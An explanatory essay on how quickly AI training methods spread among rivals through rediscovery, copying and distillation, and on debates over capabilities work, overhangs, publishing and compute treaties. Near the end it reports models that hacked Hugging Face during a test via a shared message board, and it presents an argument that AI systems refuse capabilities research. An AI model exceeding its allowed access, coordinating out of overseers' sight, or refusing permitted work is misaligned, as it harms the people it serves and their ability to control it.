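| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Company, UK and US | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Latent attention | 2024 | Company, China | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Company, US and France | 3.9 × 10²³ |

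Barnett concluded that governments probably couldn't slow the improvement of algorithms dramatically by limiting compute alone. About half of the 36 innovations he studied would still have been possible under either of two limits: eight H100s per researcher, or total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute. Nine took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a short test.

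Few rivals, then, would have lacked the compute for about half of the innovations. Yet companies produced 29 of the 36 and universities only seven. Five of those seven used hardware no faster than three H100s, so universities do sometimes make discoveries that need little compute. People at a company training large models see which problems are expensive, and that knowledge may help them more than the chips do. Counting every group that had the compute for an experiment will therefore overestimate how many would have tried it.

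Teams based at least partly in the United States produced 24 of the innovations, and teams in China produced six. Barnett warns that the Chinese share is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3.

The compute figures are a lower bound on what the researchers used, because they leave out failed attempts and most of the later work needed to show that a method works at scale. A careful rival could have used less compute than these figures. The catalogue also covers only pretraining methods that open developers adopted, so it omits anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret.

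Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a month of work on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Frontier developers would all have that much compute but most universities would not, so independent discovery would increasingly depend on a handful of companies.

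### Copying from papers and people

The clearest measured case of copying is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, before DeepMind had published its paper. The team knew the general design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture, the loss function or the training methods. Its model scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and probably took about half as much compute to train.

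Even when a method is fully described, rivals need time to copy it. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood the method instantly would still need to train a new model with it, which might take three months. It would usually run its own experiments first. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that follow the frontier, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Meta used about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP for scaling-law experiments for Llama 3 in 2024, two years after DeepMind published its Chinchilla scaling laws.

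A published method can spread quickly. Moonshot, for example, used a variant of Muon in a trillion-parameter model within about a year of Muon's publication.

Employees who change companies can bring knowledge that no paper contains, such as which promising ideas failed. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others move from smaller companies to larger ones, and the companies with the most compute also pay the most. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Hiring therefore probably spreads secrets faster among the leading American companies than from them to China.

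### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation is faster than rediscovering a method, and it needs little data. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 per cent, so a student model can be too small to learn what the teacher can do.

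Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these could amount to 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used. Google has made similar complaints. One actor allegedly sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but not eliminate it. A distilled model usually still needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts to reason well across many kinds of task. The leader can also limit distillation by keeping its best models private, as several companies have done with at least some of theirs.

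Distillation copies a model's behavior but doesn't reveal how its developer trained it. A rival could not learn from Kimi K2's answers, however many it collected, that Moonshot used the Muon optimizer. Training on those answers might give the rival some of the ability that Muon helped to produce, but it wouldn't make the rival's next pretraining run any cheaper.

### How far open models are behind

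The best public measurements of how quickly followers catch up come from comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Using data from January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months.

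Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lag the best closed models by four months. For each day, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher. The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year, so six months also fits better with the average gap of 8 points.

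Even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test about assembling IKEA furniture.

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide recent AI history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. They find that this time has halved with each era. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) makes a similar comparison using an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

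| Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | More than 12 | *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |

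The last two rows show that the measured catch-up time depends heavily on the tests used. GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2 by one measure, but only 3.4 months to match GPT-5.2's successor by another. The halving is also less regular if the latest era starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. In that case, the time fell from 8.5 months to six.

This trend is consistent with Epoch AI's slight increase, because followers may match the first model of an era sooner while the leaders release new models faster. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days in the latest era, and every 120 days in the era before.

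### Why a lag in capability is not a lag in one technique

A follower can match the leader's score without replicating its method, so these figures don't show the replication lag of a typical method. The follower can distil the leader's model, as described above. It can use more compute, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 4, which took several times as much as GPT-5. Or it can solve the same problem with a different method, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did when they made attention over long texts more efficient.

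A follower that knows every method can still be behind because it has fewer chips. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, having a tenth of the leader's compute puts a follower about 11 months behind. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese developers seem to be less than 11 months behind, so they are probably making up part of the difference through distillation or better methods.

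Moonshot was about half a year behind OpenAI in capability, but it may have trained its model much more efficiently than OpenAI had trained GPT-5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148, close to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

Release dates also distort the comparison, because the date of transformative AI depends on the training runs, which can finish months earlier. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days for a more recent Anthropic model. If a closed company waits almost four months to release a model and an open developer releases its own immediately, a four-month lag between the releases means a lag of nearly eight months between the training runs.

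### Secrecy and publication

The leading American companies publish few details of their training methods, but Chinese developers have published many of theirs, often with the model itself. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the most discussed open models of the previous year all came from China. Before that, they were mostly Meta's Llama models.

Keeping a method secret delays rivals from copying it, but has less effect on how soon they discover it independently. They may even discover it sooner than they would have built on a published version, because they keep working on the problem when a competitor solves it in private. In Merton's terms, duplicates that would have been abandoned after publication are completed instead. Secrecy also hides these duplicates, so outsiders would date the discovery of Muon to 2024 even if three companies had something like it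 in 2023.

When Chinese developers publish their methods, the leading AI companies can copy them. DeepSeek described latent attention in May 2024, and any company with more chips could then use it in a larger training run. Copying matters most for gains that grow with scale, because the companies with the most compute benefit most from them. A method from a developer six months behind the frontier can therefore bring forward the arrival of transformative AI, provided the developer publishes it and nobody at the frontier would have found it in time.

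Developers can quickly change their policies on releasing models. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. Meta argued for open models in 2024, then moved towards closed ones, and later said it would eventually offer open versions again. A forecaster can't assume that a method from one of these companies will still be public in five years.

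### A checklist for one gain

These questions help to estimate P for a particular gain, and to judge how far the gain would spread.

1. **How many groups are working on it?** Count everyone who might find an equally large saving by another method. Several developers are redesigning attention for long texts, so a new variant probably has a low P. Christiano's rule of thumb is that a team that is small compared with all previous work on a problem rarely makes a giant improvement, and that this becomes rarer as a field grows.

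2. **Is the need obvious?** A memory shortage or a slow kernel shows up in every developer's costs, and people will keep looking until they fix it. An error in accepted advice can survive much longer. Developers who trusted Kaplan's rule had no particular reason to check it, and this is where a shared blind spot is most likely.

3. **What does the decisive experiment cost?** If eight chips are enough, hundreds of groups could run it, though most won't think of it. If it takes 10²³ FLOP, only large companies can, but they also have the most to gain from the answer. Low cost lowers P only if people have a reason to try the experiment.

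4. **Does the gain show at small scale?** If it does, a university or a hobbyist might find it. If it appears only in large models, a small group may test the idea and wrongly reject it, which leaves fewer groups that could find it. P is then higher than the number of people who have had the idea would suggest.

5. **Can others read it off a released model?** Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture, including the number of experts and the type of attention. The optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the choice of training text don't show in the same way, so rivals depend on the developer's paper or its former employees. This question concerns copying, so the answer doesn't change P. If the inventor is behind the frontier, though, it helps determine whether the leader gets the method in time to use it.

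## Whether it matters that others would do the work anyway

If rivals would soon make the same advance, the team that makes it first may barely change the date of transformative AI. Some researchers who worry about the risks of AI use this to defend working on capabilities. Their argument goes like this:

1. Other people will make this advance soon.
2. Making it now therefore brings transformative AI forward very little.
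3. The benefits of making it now, such as skills, influence and better safety research, can therefore outweigh the harm.

Only people who think it would be harmful for transformative AI to arrive sooner need the argument that others would do the work anyway. Their main reason is that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and a very capable misaligned system might kill everyone. A later arrival gives researchers more time to solve alignment.

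### Whether others would have developed RLHF

The best-known case is Paul Christiano's work on RLHF at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says he wanted to get a basic alignment method working so that people could study its failures and fix them. Critics say the method made AI more profitable and so sped up progress. Christiano thinks RLHF had little effect on revenue at first, and that the more valuable it became, the more likely someone else was to develop it.

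One critic said that Anthropic was the only capabilities-focused lab besides OpenAI to build its own RLHF system before ChatGPT came out, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic doubted this, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI.

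Christiano and the critic also disagreed about whether a simpler method would have worked as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. OpenAI may have changed the training data too, so even that difference might not come from RLHF. The critic cited Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that the critic considered it unviable as a product. Microsoft had apparently trained Sydney without RLHF, but this was a guess, and another commenter thought the company had simply trained it poorly.

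A more general objection is that people who use this argument are too confident about what others would have done. Few researchers work at the frontier, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure to find every improvement. An idea can also seem obvious to the person who had it and to nobody else. Critics cite chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers. They say that a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the trick for years before it spread, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. Another participant replied that laboratories had often discussed the idea and that it spread once models were good enough to benefit from it, which would mean the delay had almost no effect.

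Even if others would soon have developed RLHF, that doesn't make the work a good idea. The safety research that RLHF made possible would also have come soon anyway, so both the harm and the benefit of the work are smaller. Christiano argues that companies would have waited until RLHF mattered commercially, and he wanted research on its weaknesses to start before then. This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on the head start being worth more to safety than to capabilities, which can't be settled by showing that others would have done the work.

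### Whether an early advance has larger effects later

On an exponential curve, a jump worth one month of progress brings every later milestone forward by one month, whether the jump comes early or late. Some critics argue that a small advance can have large effects because progress compounds. They drew two exponential curves, one slightly above the other, and the higher one reached a dangerous level much sooner. Commenters pointed out that the "small" difference in the graph was worth a third to a half of all the time remaining.

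The critics also considered a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If this grows by 20 per cent a year, it will be worth about $12 billion after ten years. But if total investment starts at $200 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money stays at 1 per cent of the total. That is about 20 days' growth, so investment is about 20 days ahead of where it would have been, both at the start and ten years later.

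A discovery can have larger effects if it changes what other people do. In a related debate in 2023, one participant guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months, mostly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Another replied that releasing a product three months early doesn't bring transformative AI three months closer, because the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed and research would have continued during the delay. The earlier release also got governments' attention sooner. The reply is convincing about companies that were already at the frontier, but less so about investors and rivals who joined because of the release.

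Small contributions can also add up if every safety researcher decides that theirs is negligible. The eighth respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds only 1/6,000. The ninth replied in effect that researchers are not interchangeable, because a few of the best account for much of the field's progress. Both can be right, because a typical engineer can reasonably ignore their effect on when transformative AI arrives, but an exceptional researcher can't. Neither can a major laboratory or funder, as the eighth respondent acknowledged.

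### Whether the benefits are large enough

The third respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey thought the harm of capabilities work far outweighs its benefits. One reason is that some alignment problems take years to solve, even with AGI to study. Suppose one takes 20 years without AGI and 10 years with it, and humanity has five years after inventing AGI before someone causes a catastrophe. Researchers can do half the work in those five years, so they need ten years before AGI to do the other half. If AGI arrives in nine years instead of ten, they run out of time with 5 per cent of the problem unsolved.

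The fifth respondent thought there was no plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, and advised people to take jobs that don't advance the frontier. The ninth rejected the idea of speeding up "friendly" companies so that they reach AGI first, and called people who act on it extremely irresponsible. The seventh would accept some capabilities research if it had a large benefit of another kind, but advised people to be sceptical by default.

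The eighth and tenth respondents thought people worried too much. The eighth expected important safety ideas to come from fields that now look like capabilities research, such as continual learning, and wanted people who understand the risks to have influence throughout machine learning. The tenth agreed that speeding up capabilities is bad, but thought one employee's effect is usually small enough for the benefits to outweigh it. The tenth also advised employees to spend perhaps 5 per cent of their working time questioning what their company does, and to make sure they could afford to leave. The second respondent thought some safety research is so closely tied to capabilities that people should do both.

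AI companies can also influence the people who join them. The first respondent had noticed that employees tend to start believing alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that wishful thinking and social pressure were partly responsible. The fourth thought the arguments on each side were about equally strong, and would support taking a capabilities job to learn skills only if the person kept friends who worry about AI risk.

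The eleventh cared most about whether the first few companies to develop transformative AI could trust each other enough to agree on rules. A capabilities job could be worthwhile if it helped build that trust. But if the employee had an idea that would bring AGI forward by six months, telling the employer would probably do more harm than good.

These answers predate ChatGPT. The field is much larger now, so an ordinary engineer makes up a smaller share of it. But if transformative AI is closer, there is less time to benefit from new skills and promotions.

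### Whether slowing down leads to a sudden jump

An overhang is progress that developers could make quickly but haven't yet made. For example, if a law limited the size of training runs for five years and then expired, companies might jump straight to much larger ones, leaving researchers and governments little time to study each new level of capability. Some people conclude from this that it is safer to make progress now.

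Christiano applied this argument to RLHF. Without it, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. One defender of the argument roughly estimated that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because it takes time to make chips, train researchers and increase investment. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later. If a year close to the end is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, the two effects cancel out. Even this defender thought that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since around GPT-3.

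AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for a limit on training compute to cause rapid progress later. Companies must suddenly escape the limit, either by finding a way around it or because governments lift it, and they must be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. A full catch-up is unlikely, because developers learn from each large run how to do the next one. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment and talented staff, and a pause would reduce all of these.

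*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023 and published later, adds that safety researchers would lose much time with the most advanced models only if developers used up the overhang faster than they would otherwise have passed through the final, most dangerous stretch. If that stretch would normally last two years, developers would have to catch up within months.

A commenter calculated how much the effective compute of the largest training run could jump after a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good, would give 64 times as much compute per dollar. The commenter assumed another factor of 64 from better algorithms and that companies would be willing to double their spending every year, which brings the total increase to about 32,000-fold. If growth instead follows more typical rates, with price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year,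 software efficiency threefold and spending twofold, the increase would be about 700-fold, or less if the pause slowed any of the three.

The size of the jump therefore depends on what the pause covers. If governments banned only the largest training runs, companies would keep buying chips to run existing models and could keep improving their algorithms. If governments also stopped the research, much less progress would have built up by the time the pause ended.

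*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) concludes that there are none. This is weak evidence against an overhang in AI, because few technologies have had a long pause in one input while the others kept improving.

The overhang argument also gives little support to publishing a new optimiser or architecture. AI Impacts notes that slowing the spread of ideas clearly doesn't create an overhang in the way that limiting compute might. The sixth respondent's version of the argument is that if companies spend more on training now, they will have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is close. That is a reason for larger training runs today, but it supports efficiency research only if the same gains would otherwise have come all at once.

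### The case for an earlier date

Some people want transformative AI to come sooner. A commenter on *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* argued that not advancing AI is antisocial because such a powerful technology could relieve a great deal of human misery.

This argument deserves to be taken seriously because even a short delay could mean millions of deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If transformative AI quickly prevented nearly all deaths, bringing it forward by 49 days would save about 8 million lives, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the people alive today. For someone who counts only people alive today, the earlier date would be worthwhile if the haste raised the chance of everyone dying by less than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept only a much smaller increase.

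Another argument is that the world is already dangerous without AGI. One commenter suggested that someone might put the chance of catastrophe from AGI at 10 per cent and the chance without it at 11 per cent, because of war, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Those estimates would favour building AGI over never building it, but most people who want to slow down don't propose giving it up forever. If the 11 per cent is spread over a century, a delay of 49 days adds only about 0.016 percentage points of risk.

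Reaching AGI earlier could also reduce the risk from AI itself. The fourth respondent thought fewer companies might be able to build AGI if it came sooner, which could make it easier for them to cooperate. Others argue that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, because theory alone hasn't got them far. But that is mainly a reason to want more time with advanced models, which bringing AGI forward doesn't guarantee.

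### Asking researchers to stop, or to stop publishing

In his 2023 post *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, Nate Soares of MIRI asked people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake. He exempted alignment researchers whose work advances capabilities as a regrettable side effect, and he thinks humanity should build AGI eventually.

One reader objected that almost anyone could claim this exception. Another pointed out that many people openly push the frontier because they think it is good, so the request does apply to somebody. A job-seeker asked where the boundary was. The answer in the comments was that building products with existing models is fine, but even interface or infrastructure work at a company advancing the frontier is not. Someone else applied the argument that others would do the work anyway to a whole country, asking how the request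 could have any effect when China exists.

The sixth respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey thought publicly disclosed AGI-bottleneck work is "probably net harmful, but not obviously so". Keeping the work private or limiting how people use it might remove the harm entirely, but these precautions can fail and can also reduce the benefit to alignment. The respondent advised people to avoid bottleneck work, even if it would be good for their careers, unless it clearly helps alignment or they take careful precautions. Students needn't worry about this, because their projects rarely matter much.

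The fifth respondent saw openness itself as the problem and objected to publishing methods, releasing models and even showing off exciting results. The third thought private capabilities research could be acceptable if the team understands the danger and can tell when a system is unsafe to release. But this respondent expected most teams that promise secrecy to leave enough clues for rivals to follow. They would become properly secret only when it was too late.

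Safety researchers also disagree about whether to publish less of their own work. Some argue that nearly any insight into AI helps capabilities more than alignment, because capabilities research has far more people and money, so alignment researchers should share ideas only in private. Others reply that people can't think well in such secrecy, and that the field has plenty of ideas but lacks evidence about which ones work.

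Hyena Hierarchy, an architecture that promised to handle much longer texts, is a disputed example. Its paper cites interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network and which many people consider safety work. A defender of such research had asked for one important advance that it had decisively influenced, but a citation doesn't show decisive influence. The defender also suggested measuring a method's effect on both safety tests and general capabilities, so that researchers needn't rely on their own judgement of whether it helps safety more than capabilities.

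People agree more about AGI-bottleneck work. One researcher who rejected the call for secrecy still thought people should reconsider publishing a better way to initialise a network or raise chip utilisation once experiments had shown that it works. Another commenter, who was more open to publishing academic research, would strongly oppose publishing an algorithm that drastically cut the compute needed for a given capability. Rivals can easily find vague ideas, but publishing a tested method with a measured gain gives them something they can use.

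### Restricting the research by law

If others would do the work anyway, a rule that binds everyone can achieve what one person's refusal can't. Most proposals for such a rule start by limiting training compute, because large training runs need many chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

A limit on compute alone becomes weaker as training gets more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years a run at the limit will be as effective as one 27 times larger would have been at the start. Better data, architectures and optimisers all have this effect. Faster kernels and lower-precision arithmetic instead let a developer reach the limit with fewer chips, which could make an illegal run easier to hide.

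*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would set FLOP limits on training runs and enforce them by tracking AI chips and verifying how people use them. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or that makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe applications.

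By that definition, most work on cheaper frontier training would probably be illegal. Faster kernels might be covered on two grounds, since they advance capabilities and could make hidden training runs easier. The draft relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification to stop banned research. Enforcing the ban would be much harder than finding a large data centre, because many important experiments, including those behind the Transformer, needed only a few chips.

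Including China answers part of the objection to Soares's request, but only if both governments agree, and according to the draft, the political will doesn't yet exist. A later collapse of the agreement could cause the kind of jump described in the overhang argument, although a ban on research should make that jump smaller. AI Impacts suggests planning for the end of a limit, for example by raising it gradually or requiring safety tests for large runs.

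Another objection is that a research ban would also stop useful safety work. Critics of a pause point out that before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study and spent much of their time on theory. They also doubt that a regulator could separate alignment work from capabilities work when researchers often can't.

In 2026, an open letter called for people to prepare for the possibility of "pacing the frontier", or deliberately controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), describes how an incident at OpenAI alarmed many people and strengthened the case for being able to slow down. For months, OpenAI had trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. It discovered this only after its models hacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The incident also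 suggests that a slowdown would be hard to enforce, because if a company can overlook something like this in its own training runs, an outside inspector could easily miss a banned experiment.

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, David Manheim wants AI systems to turn down such work. He points out that companies plan to have AI take over more and more of the research, leaving people less able to make the important decisions. If models refused, progress could slow even without a treaty. But the companies that want the research done also train the models and can change what they refuse. A model would also have to recognise capabilities research, and a request to speed up a kernel or filter a dataset looks much like ordinary programming.
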